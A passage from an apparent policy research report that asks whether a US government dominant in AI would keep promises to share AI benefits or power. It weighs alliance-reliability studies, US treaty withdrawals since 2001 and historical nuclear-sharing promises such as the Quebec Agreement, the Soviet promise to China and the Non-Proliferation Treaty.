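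The alliance record gives mixed evidence on whether a dominant United States would keep a promise to share AI income. If danger makes states break promises, a country that nobody can threaten would have little reason to do so, but its government could still break a promise because it wants to keep the money. In an earlier draft, Gibler and Nieman (2019) separate alliances meant to deter an attack, which they find especially unreliable, from alliances that serve other purposes in regions already at peace. They attribute the second kind's good record largely to the fact that nobody is likely to invoke those alliances. A promise to share AI income is more like the second kind, but recipients would invoke it every time a payment was due.

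### When a state's power changes

Leeds reasons that governments seldom go to the trouble of making an alliance they expect to break, so violations should come mainly from states that lose little by breaking their word, or from changes since the alliance began. She finds strong support for this. The finding that matters most for AI is that changes in a state's power and in how it makes policy after it signs both strongly predicted violation.

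Those two changes closely match the power-shift and type-shift problems. In Leeds's data, states usually meant their promises when they made them, and broke them because circumstances had changed. Recipients of an American promise to share AI dominance would therefore need to know how much stronger the United States was likely to become before it had to keep the promise, and whether the same institutions would still be making its decisions.

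AI dominance would be a far larger change in power than anything in the data. The states Leeds studied rose and fell over decades, and even the strongest had rivals that could hurt them. If ordinary changes in power were enough to make states break their treaties, a change that removed every rival would be an obvious cause for concern.

That extrapolation is reasonable but uncertain, because a change in power can mean growth or decline. A state that has become weaker may break its promise because helping has become too risky. France in 1938 could be an example, since Germany had rearmed and France faced a much more dangerous war than the one it had agreed to risk. A state that has become stronger can help but may no longer need its ally. Only the second case applies to AI dominance. If decline caused most of the violations, the finding would be weaker evidence about an AI leader than it appears.

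Rivals may notice such changes too. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford (2023) treat a recent shift in military capabilities as a sign that challengers have revised their view of an alliance's reliability. They conclude that less reliable alliances are worse at deterring disputes, but that those disputes are less likely to escalate. If foreign governments already read power shifts this way, they would probably discount an American promise before the United States had done anything to break it.

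No study of alliance records appears to test whether democracies that grew much stronger after signing kept their promises better than autocracies that did the same. Such a test would need cases in which a democracy had grown much stronger before a war triggered the treaty, and these are rare. Suppose democracies owed a quarter of Leeds's 143 obligations, or about 36, and seven of those were owed by states that had become much stronger since signing. If five of the seven were honored, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 29 to 96 percent.

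The American cases after 1945 do not fill this gap. The United States signed its treaty with Taiwan in 1954, its agreement with Pakistan in 1959 and its Latin American pacts in the 1940s. Its lead over other countries was greatest at the end of the Second World War and then shrank as Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union recovered. So it had not grown much stronger relative to other states between the signing and the test in any of the five cases.

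### From fighting to sharing

Fighting for an ally can be much worse for a state's leaders than paying money to foreigners, so a promise to share AI benefits might be easier to keep than a promise to fight. A promise to share power is more like an alliance, because a government asked to hand over its best models, or to let another state veto how it uses them, could see this as a threat to its own security, as it would a war.

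Alliance promises are also rarely tested, and the test is usually an enemy attack, which the promiser doesn't choose and everyone can see. A promise to share AI could have to be kept every year. Suppose a state has a 75 percent chance of making each year's delivery, the same as the rate at which allies met their obligations in Leeds's data. If the years were independent, it would have only a 6 percent chance of making ten deliveries in a row. It would need to be about 97 percent reliable each year to have a 75 percent chance of making all ten. In practice, one year's delivery makes the next more likely, because officials and companies build their plans around it. Even so, a 75 percent rate for promises that are usually tested once should not reassure anyone who depends on a delivery every year.

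Scoring promises as either honoured or violated also works poorly for AI. Storm suggests that researchers should measure degrees of reliability, since an ally can help a great deal without going to war. Researchers who asked only whether AI deliveries had continued would count a promise as kept even if only half the promised computing power arrived.

Leaders who sign only promises they expect to honour also distort the record. This caution works badly when leaders can't tell how much they would gain by breaking a promise, so some of the democracies' good record may not carry over to AI. The alliance data support trusting a democracy's promise modestly more than an autocracy's when the two face similar circumstances. But they are no reason to expect democracies to remain more reliable after a change in power as large as AI dominance.

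## Treaty withdrawals: what happens when a new leader takes office

An alliance can last for decades without facing a war, so many promises end instead when a new leader takes office and withdraws. Democracies replace their leaders often, which should make their promises short-lived unless something holds new leaders to the commitments they inherit, as studies of the twentieth century suggest it does. Since 2001, however, the United States has left several major agreements, some of them soon after a change of president.

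### New leaders and inherited alliances

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They looked for new leaders who relied on different groups in society from their predecessors, as when a party backed by trade unions replaces one backed by business. Non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end after such a change, but democracies were not.

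In the interview *Book Talk*, Mattes (2023) gives two reasons why policies may be more stable in democracies when leaders change. First, a leader who needs about half the vote has to win over many people who supported the previous leader, and so tends to want similar policies. A military ruler, by contrast, may depend on a small group that has nothing in common with the last ruler's. Second, legislatures, officials and courts may block democratic leaders who do want a change. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country stayed in.

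The pattern holds for some other policies but not for trade. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) compares alliances, UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were often steadier than other states in the first three, but in trade, new leaders with different supporters changed course in democracies too. Mattes describes trade as an issue that voters care about and that clearly divides them into winners and losers. Sending scarce chips or AI income abroad would probably divide them in the same way, so a promise to share AI may be vulnerable to a change of leader, as trade policy is.

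Even trade policy can survive a change of party. President Biden kept much of President Trump's trade policy, which Mattes attributes partly to both men competing for the same blue-collar voters. Recipients of AI benefits would be safer if both parties needed the votes of people who gain from sharing them.

Leaders also abandon alliances when circumstances change. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. About 34 percent ended in violation, and in another 25 percent the members agreed to replace the alliance with one on different terms. Both kinds of early ending were more likely after a member's power or political system changed, the outside threat shrank, or a member found a new ally. Democracy made violation less likely.

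AI dominance would bring about two of these changes at once, by making a state stronger and shrinking the threats it faces.

### How often states walk out

Outright withdrawal from international organisations is rare. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The political science website Good Authority reports that withdrawals occurred in only 2 percent of country-years, and that an update to 2026 shows no rise over the past 10 to 15 years. If a typical country belonged to 50 organisations, its chance of leaving any particular one in a given year would be about 1 in 2,500.

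Countries are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have diverged from other members' and when their power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that a declining state has reason to act while it still has influence, whereas a rising state can expect better terms if it waits. Populism and nationalism do not predict withdrawal in general, although they matter in some cases.

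By this reasoning, the United States would be unlikely to leave an AI-sharing organisation while its lead was growing. It could stay and demand new terms once it was dominant. Governments already threaten to leave organisations to get better terms, and they carry out only about one threat in ten. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States, and withdrew the threat. Recipients of shared AI could face such demands repeatedly, with no comparable threat to make in return.

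About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under President Reagan and went back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. UNESCO can survive such gaps, but a country that had closed its own AI programme in return for American deliveries might not recover from a four-year interruption, even if the next president resumed deliveries.

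### How long American agreements last

The legal form of an American promise seems to affect how long it lasts. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* followed 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Five percent were treaties, and the rest were executive agreements, most of which Congress had authorised. By the end of the period, 20 percent of all the agreements were no longer in force.

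Nyarko then estimated that a typical agreement from 1982 had a 15 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty, and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after controlling for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate. Nyarko's proposed explanation is that a president who takes the trouble to win over two-thirds of the Senate is serious about the promise.

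Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many executive agreements are meant to end. During the 1950s and 1960s, for example, the United States made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods. Nyarko's method would count the end of each as a failure, although the two countries kept cooperating. In a random sample that included 76 American agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They also more often concerned matters in which nobody could predict who would gain. The difference between 15 and 50 percent therefore overstates how much less reliable executive agreements are.

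Nobody can predict the gains from AI, so Koremenos's argument would favour a series of short agreements that the parties renew. Her example of the International Coffee Agreement shows the danger of this approach when one country is becoming dominant. The 1962 agreement gave each exporter a quota for a limited period. As African producers grew, later agreements reduced Brazil's share of exports from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent by 1983. Renewal kept the cooperation going because the terms could change with the balance of power. If the United States were pulling ahead in AI, each renewal would probably leave the other countries with less.

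### American withdrawals since 2001

Presidents decided on every withdrawal in the table without a vote in Congress. Congress could in principle have passed a law against any of them, but it would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The last column lists other ways to stop or hinder each withdrawal.

| Agreement | How the United States joined | How it left | What could have stopped or hindered the exit |
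|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences | Nixon signed it in 1972; the Senate approved it 88–2 | George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and it ended in June 2002 | Congress could have refused to pay for new defences. A judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members |
| Iran nuclear deal, which exchanged relief from sanctions for limits on Iran's nuclear programme | Obama agreed to it in 2015 as a political commitment | Trump ended the relief in May 2018 | Congress could have repealed the sanctions, which Obama had only waived |
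| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles | Reagan signed it in 1987; the Senate approved it 93–5 | Trump gave notice in February 2019 and left in August | Congress could have refused to pay for the missiles it banned |
| Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights | George H. W. Bush signed it in 1992; the Senate approved it in 1993 | Trump gave notice in May 2020 and left in November | Congress had required 120 days' warning, but the administration did not wait |
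| Paris Agreement on climate change | Obama accepted it in 2016 without a Senate vote | Trump left in November 2020, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026 | Nobody at home. The agreement's notice rules delayed the first exit until the day after the 2020 election |
| World Health Organization | Congress authorised membership in 1948 | Trump gave notice in 2020, Biden cancelled it, and Trump left in January 2026 | The 1948 law required a year's notice and payment of dues. The United States left with dues unpaid |
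| 66 international bodies | Various | Trump ordered the exits in January 2026 | Congress could require membership of some. A later president can cancel exits still in their notice period, or rejoin |

The form of the promise mattered in the two cases where a president acted without Congress's approval. The first president from the other party withdrew the United States from the Iran deal and, for the first time, from the Paris Agreement. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about three decades, and Open Skies was in force for the United States for almost 19 years. All three survived at least two changes of party in the White House.

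Obama's sanctions relief was especially easy to end because it depended on waivers that the law required the president to keep renewing. Trump could end the relief by refusing to renew them. A promise to share AI through export licences would have the same weakness, since a president could let the licences expire.

### Who may end a treaty

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to settle whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress's consent. President Carter had recognised the government in Beijing and given Taiwan the year's notice required to end its defence treaty with the United States. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that the president needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

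The Supreme Court then, without hearing argument, ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for the president and Congress to work out. Lewis Powell thought the lawsuit was premature because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter, but he would have been willing to decide the case if it had. Only William Brennan concluded that Carter had the power, on the grounds that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise. The decision therefore did not give presidents a general right to leave treaties, although they have since acted as if it did.

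The 2023 law on NATO, sponsored by Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, creates the kind of conflict between Congress and the president that Powell was looking for. It requires the consent of the Senate or Congress for withdrawal and forbids officials to spend money on leaving. If a president defied it, the courts would have more reason to step in than they did in 1979. But they would still need a plaintiff with the right to sue, and judges have often turned away individual members of Congress.

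Open Skies is a bad precedent for such laws. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers concluded that Congress could not delay a president's withdrawal from a treaty, and the administration ignored the 120-day rule. A president who accepted that opinion might ignore the NATO law as well.

The law also cannot make a president defend anyone. NATO's treaty requires each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked, which leaves a president wide discretion. A similar law could keep the United States in an AI-sharing treaty while the country delivered less and less. Washington already does something like this elsewhere. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that it has delayed or withheld dues to UN bodies and blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization while remaining a member.

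### Reversals of AI undertakings

The departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports in January 2025. It let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely and put limits on most other countries, including NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Poland was better off, but the 18 partners lost their advantage over other countries. The Commerce Department had made the rule alone, so the administration could drop it without anyone else's agreement.

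The United States can also suspend a commitment without a change of president. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In December, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended it because it was dissatisfied with progress in trade talks, including over British food standards and a tax on digital services. The deal was not legally binding, and its text made its start depend on progress on a separate trade agreement. Washington could therefore suspend it without breaking any rule, and use the promised cooperation to press one of its closest allies on unrelated matters. British officials said at the time that they were still committed to the deal.

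The United States has also changed its position on joint AI declarations. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, refused to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. None of these texts was binding, so they provide little evidence of how the United States would treat a binding promise on AI.

### Whether polarization has ended the old continuity

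Judged by number, American agreements look durable. Four-fifths of those in Nyarko's data were still in force at the end of the period. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of these on the January 2026 withdrawal list, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, funds and programmes. The United States cannot leave some of the listed UN bodies, such as the United Nations University, because countries are not members of them. It has stayed in the UN, the World Bank and NATO.

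But counting agreements gives an extradition treaty as much weight as the Paris Agreement. Few voters have heard of most extradition treaties, and nobody campaigns on ending them. A promise to share AI dominance would be expensive and famous. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also say that the United States has less influence in the bodies on the list, and that these bodies deal with subjects, such as international development, that do not suit the current administration. AI benefits for poor countries would be another such subject.

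The evidence that polarization contributes to withdrawals is strongest where one party made the promise alone, as with Paris and Iran. Mattes warns that leaders in a polarized country have fewer moderate voters to win over and may want to undo whatever the other side did. Weaker courts and legislatures would remove the other source of stability. Her data end in 2018 and Nyarko's in 2012, so both datasets leave out most of the withdrawals in the table.

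The three arms treaties do not fit this explanation, because Republican presidents both signed and ended them. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and the Trump administration accused Russia of violating the INF and Open Skies treaties. Leaders ended the treaties mainly because they thought the strategic situation had changed, which fits what Leeds and Savun found about older alliances.

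Polarization, then, probably shortens the life of promises that only one party supports, while promises supported by both parties tend to last longer. Thirty years would be a good lifespan for an AI agreement, but AI dominance could change the strategic situation much faster than missile defence did. Even a treaty that passed 93–5 might then look outdated within a few years.

### What foreigners now expect

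Public confidence abroad in the US president falls and recovers as the office changes hands. In the typical country among 12 polled by the Pew Research Center, 17 percent of people trusted Trump to do the right thing in world affairs in 2020, and 75 percent trusted Biden to do so in 2021. But only about one person in ten in the 2021 survey called the United States a very reliable partner. People seem to have trusted the new president without assuming that the next one would be similar.

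In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran experiments in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain on people's confidence in American promises to protect other countries with nuclear weapons. Signs of political division, such as polarization, reduced that confidence, while which party held power made little difference. The researchers conclude that the damage could outlast a change of party, because the division remains. Division might weaken a promise to share AI even more, because a president can order a nuclear strike without Congress, but sharing AI would probably need its cooperation every year.

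Allied governments have responded by relying on each other as well as on Washington. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* (2026) describes how Australia, Japan, Britain and Poland have strengthened their ties with the United States while signing defence pacts among themselves. Japan, Britain and Italy are building a fighter aircraft together that they intend to be able to operate with American forces. Allied doubts about Washington began before Trump. Obama promised to shift attention to Asia, but American forces remained engaged in the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Trump's first term, Biden promised to restore American credibility, then withdrew from Afghanistan without consulting partners who had fought there.

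Japan and the Netherlands could make an American promise to share AI somewhat safer to rely on by agreeing in advance to withhold their chip-making machines together if Washington stopped sharing. They would have to act while the United States still needed the machines.

Many allies fear being drawn into American conflicts as much as they fear losing American support. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Preble, Grieco and Ashford surveyed foreign-policy specialists in 26 allied and partner countries in 2025. Almost two-thirds said their alliance with the United States made it harder to do business with China. Latin American respondents thought almost every American measure meant to reassure them, except joint exercises, made their country less secure. The sample was not representative, since most respondents were academics or worked at think tanks and non-profit organisations. Still, such specialists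 would probably see the State Department's draft letter on AI coalitions as a demand to choose sides, and an offer to share AI as part of that demand.

### Autocrats and their successors

Unlike an American president, an autocrat has a good chance of still being in power in ten years. Any promise Trump makes about AI will pass to a successor in January 2029, while Xi Jinping has no term limit. The danger to an autocrat's promises comes when he leaves power, as Lipson's argument about succession would predict. Iran left the Central Treaty Organization, its military alliance with Britain, Turkey and Pakistan, after its 1979 revolution. China had given Albania a great deal of aid since the early 1960s, but Mao's successors stopped it in 1978, less than two years after his death.

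In an invented example, a democracy changes its governing party every 8 years, and each new government has a 20 percent chance of cancelling an inherited promise. An autocrat keeps a similar promise throughout a 25-year rule, and then the successor has a 60 percent chance of cancelling it. After 20 years, the democracy's promise has a 64 percent chance of surviving, while the autocrat's is still intact. After 30 years, the chances are 51 percent for the democracy's promise and 40 percent for the autocracy's.

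The autocrat's advantage in the early years disappears if he changes his mind, because few people can stop him. Recipients also cannot know when his rule will end. Xi turned 73 in June 2026, so a Chinese promise to share AI for 20 years would probably have to survive at least one succession.

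## Historical cases: promises to share nuclear technology

The closest thing to AI dominance in modern history is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Before it began, President Franklin Roosevelt promised to share the technology with Britain. The Soviet Union later promised China a bomb, and several governments offered the world help with nuclear energy. Many of the records are now open and show who knew of the promises and how officials discussed them once they became inconvenient.

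### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

In 1941 British scientists knew more about how to build an atomic bomb than American ones. Two years later the American project was far larger, and Britain agreed to join it instead of building full-scale plants of its own. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the terms at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Scientists doing the same research would have "full and effective interchange of information and ideas". The two governments would exchange information on designing and running large plants only as they thought necessary to finish the bomb quickly. Britain would receive whatever share of the post-war commercial gains the American president considered "fair and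 just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". The leading country would therefore decide how much of the gains to share, as it would under most proposals to share AI income.

The agreement did not settle whether cooperation would outlast the war. Roosevelt and Churchill addressed this in a short note they initialled in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They agreed that full collaboration, on weapons as well as commercial uses, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This promise was far stronger than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration, because it covered the most valuable part of the technology and gave Britain a veto over ending the collaboration.

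Hardly anyone knew about the note. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk thought "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, had something to do with ships.

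The British were almost as secretive. In Hansard (1954), the record of British parliamentary debates, Churchill accepts that the wartime cabinet heard there was an agreement but not what was in it. Neither country's legislature saw or ratified the Quebec Agreement. The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard a summary in May 1947.

### Who stopped sharing first

The usual account is that Congress broke the promise without knowing it existed. In August 1946 the McMahon Act put atomic information under tight control and made no exception for allies. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later blamed the Act, telling the House of Commons that the American administration had been "fully prepared" to carry out the promise but the Senate had prevented it (Hansard).

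The United States resisted sharing atomic technology with Britain even before the McMahon Act became law. In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". The following April, Attlee asked for information on building plants. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, quotes his reply of 20 April 1946, more than three months before the Act became law. Truman called the phrase "very general" and wrote that he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it obliged the United States to help build a plant. According to Attlee, American officials had told the British when the war ended that the flow of information must stop until the two governments reached a new arrangement.

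The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947) confirm that the executive acted first. An official told the meeting that the exchange of information was "largely held up on our decision", while parts of the Act "might be held" to forbid it. He said Washington admitted the agreements were valid but had never said whether it was still bound by them. The Act was still a convenient answer to the British. Douglas (1947), the US ambassador in London, cited it when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained that the United States had not observed the wartime agreements.

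Truman had a fair point about the Quebec Agreement, which left information on large plants to special arrangements, but the Hyde Park note is much harder to read his way. It had also become politically difficult to give the British anything after a Soviet defector in Canada exposed the British physicist Alan Nunn May as a spy.

Truman's other reason is more relevant to AI. The day before signing the November memorandum, the same three leaders had announced that they would ask the United Nations to bring atomic energy under international control. Truman wrote that he would not want people to say that he had agreed the very next morning to help Britain build another plant. American negotiators also pointed out that the UN Charter requires members to register their international agreements, so a new secret deal was impossible and a public one might upset the UN talks. The United States thus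 used its promise to seek international control as a reason not to keep the promise to Britain. A president who had promised Japan early access to AI models could likewise use a wider agreement with China as a reason not to provide it.

Attlee had few places to appeal. He reminded Truman in June that Britain had put its effort into radar and jet engines "in the confident belief" that it would get the results of the American work. Truman sent no immediate reply, since Congress was still debating the bill. The Quebec Agreement had assigned disputes over its meaning to a joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, but the committee was already deadlocked. Attlee then asked Mackenzie King to support the British reading. King declined, according to a note the U.S. State Department (1946) kept with the Canadian embassy's reply.

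### Whether Congress would have kept the promise

Churchill thought the McMahon Act passed because the Quebec Agreement had been kept secret. He showed McMahon the agreement in Washington in January 1952, and told Parliament two years later that the senator had immediately replied that the Act would not exist if he and his colleagues had known about the agreement. McMahon had died by then, and Churchill had a reason to tell the story because, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Origins of the Draft History*, he planned to persuade Congress to relax the Act by publicising what Britain had contributed. But McMahon himself had said publicly that nobody told his committee about the agreements when it wrote the law.

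A better guide is how members of Congress behaved once they knew about the agreement. They most disliked the clause requiring British consent before the United States used the bomb. In November 1947 the State Department told two leading senators that it wanted to scrap the clause and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Defence Secretary James Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that one of them, Arthur Vandenberg, was satisfied but said he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the department failed. At a meeting in July 1949, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive", and Senator Eugene Millikin felt that "we held all the aces", according to the U.S. State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949).

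Most voters agreed with them. In a poll that September, 72 percent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. The agreements were still secret, so the poll cannot show how many would have changed their minds if they had known of a promise. In Chaudoin's experiments, though, people who already had a view on a policy cared little about a broken agreement. Earlier disclosure might have won Britain an exemption in the 1946 law, but it seems unlikely to have won Britain the plant designs.

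### What Britain had to bargain with

Britain had uranium that the Americans needed. The two countries bought it jointly, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and in July 1946 they agreed to split new supplies equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its share piled up while the American programme ran short. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on raw materials, where they gained, but reluctant everywhere else. This account comes from *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's own atomic energy adviser.

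By late 1947 the British uranium stockpile was about 3,200 tons, and the British negotiators who came to Washington that winter had orders not to ship any of it. They went home midway through the talks for new instructions. The agreement of 7 January 1948 gave the United States all the Congo's production for two years, let it draw down most of the British stockpile, and ended the Quebec Agreement, along with Britain's say over the use of the bomb. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told the congressional committee, "We stand to learn more than we give," and added that the deal was informal enough not to need the Senate's confirmation.

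Britain gave up its uranium while waiting for Marshall Plan aid, so the United States had the greater leverage. American diplomats did not want to link the two openly. George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, had warned that doing so would bring severe criticism if it became known. Vandenberg was more willing to do so. The case is relevant to the Netherlands and Japan, whose chip-making machines give them leverage over an American AI programme only as long as Washington cannot threaten to withhold something they need more, such as military protection.

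The breach did the United States very little harm. Britain remained an ally and joined NATO in 1949. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, tested one in October 1952 and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That autumn the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States became more willing to pool scientific work with its allies. Congress amended the law in 1958 to allow the sharing of weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed a new agreement in July 1958. Congress could have blocked it but did not, and it is still in force.

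### What Khrushchev promised Mao

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb, technical data on how to make one, and missiles. Nikita Khrushchev needed Mao's support. Rivals in the Soviet leadership had tried to remove him in June, and communist parties from around the world were about to meet in Moscow.

Relations soon deteriorated. Mao refused a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine fleet, and in 1958 he shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen without telling Moscow what he intended. Khrushchev wanted a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and giving China a bomb would have made that impossible. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party's leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not send the bomb or the data. China made the broken promise public in August 1963, when the two governments were already denouncing each other openly.

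| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union and China |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | September 1944 | October 1957 |
| Written refusal | April 1946, after 19 months | June 1959, after 20 months |
| Who refused | The next president, and then Congress | The leader who had made the promise |
| Warning | Little before the information stopped; several months of public debate before the Act | Delays in delivery, then a letter |
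| Where the recipient appealed | The joint committee, the president, Canada, later Congress | The Soviet leadership |
| Repair | Limited exchange from 1948, weapon designs from 1958 | None |
| Recipient's first test | October 1952 | October 1964 |

The United States broke its promise to Britain at least as quickly as the Soviet Union broke its promise to China. Having the same leader throughout did not make the Soviet promise more reliable, since Khrushchev changed his own mind. The Soviet breach was more thorough, however. In the summer of 1960 Moscow recalled nearly 1,400 experts from China, many of whom took their blueprints with them, while the United States kept buying uranium jointly with Britain and continued talks.

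The two cases differ most in whether nuclear cooperation resumed, and a democracy's many centres of power may have helped. British governments could lobby American scientists, officials, a new president and individual senators, and over twelve years they won enough support to change the law. Chinese leaders could appeal only to the Soviet leadership, and Khrushchev's successors were no friendlier. But Britain and the United States faced the same enemy throughout, while the Soviet Union and China came close to war in 1969. Two democracies that had become enemies might not have resumed cooperation either.

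China lost less than the letter of June 1959 suggests, because the Soviet Union had already delivered equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which produced the fuel for the first Chinese bomb. Moscow could not take back what it had shipped or what its experts had taught. Similarly, a country could not take back an AI model once a recipient had its full parameters, but it could cut off access over the internet. Recipients should therefore want early delivery in a form they can keep.

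### Offers to every country

While it was refusing to share with Britain, the United States offered to share atomic energy with everyone. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and once the system was working the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

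The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with every country destroying its bombs within three months of a treaty, and it wanted to keep the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American principles by 10 votes to 0 in December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to an Eisenhower presidential library chronology posted online by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The principles never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

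American officials were not sure they would have carried out the plan. In September 1947 Forrestal asked his colleagues what would happen if the Soviets agreed to it. George Marshall, the secretary of state, replied that the United States was committed and would have to accept. But he said that American confidence in Soviet good faith would affect the schedule for handing over control, and that Washington would re-examine its whole position before agreeing to any timetable. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of war, wanted to reconsider the policy and perhaps abandon the plan. Moscow had its own reasons for refusing, since it was already building a bomb. Still, any government offered a share of AI after the leader has won should ask who sets the timetable.

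President Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. Countries with nuclear material would give some to an international agency, which would pass it on for power, medicine and farming. A draft outline of such an agency, also in ICAAD's collection, expected members to supply "reasonable amounts" and postponed deciding whether the agency would hold any material itself. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow peaceful cooperation, and the United States then supplied research reactors and fuel mostly through its own agreements with dozens of countries, to which it could attach conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but did not receive uranium for a fuel bank of its own until 2019.

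India's experience shows how a public promise can fail. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India objected that the law changed the terms of an existing agreement. American shipments ended, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s, about ten years before the agreement was due to expire. The United States could reasonably reply that India had misused other countries' help, though not the Tarapur fuel. Congress could make a similar argument against a country that had let an American AI model leak.

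The most important of the open promises is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under it, almost every country without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them. Article IV promises these countries "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI commits every member, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty is the nearest precedent for asking rivals to give up their own AI programmes in return for a share. Article IV resembles benefit-sharing, and Article VI power-sharing.

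Countries have received substantial help under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including reactors, training and support for radiotherapy. Many developing countries complain that suppliers withhold technology, chiefly for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which can also produce material for bombs. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed a group to coordinate limits on such sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its export rules, although India had never joined the treaty and by then had a nuclear arsenal. Countries that had kept their treaty commitments could fairly ask what they had gained by doing so.

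Article VI, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament clause, has a worse reputation. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow. New START, which limited their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Britain and France have far fewer warheads than they had in 1990, though Britain raised its ceiling in 2021. China has more than doubled its arsenal in a decade. This modestly favours the democracies, but Russia has also cut deeply since the 1980s.

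Countries without nuclear weapons once had leverage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to lapse or be renewed after 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent, partly in return for a promise to conclude a ban on nuclear tests. President Clinton signed the ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states did not accept the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken a promise.

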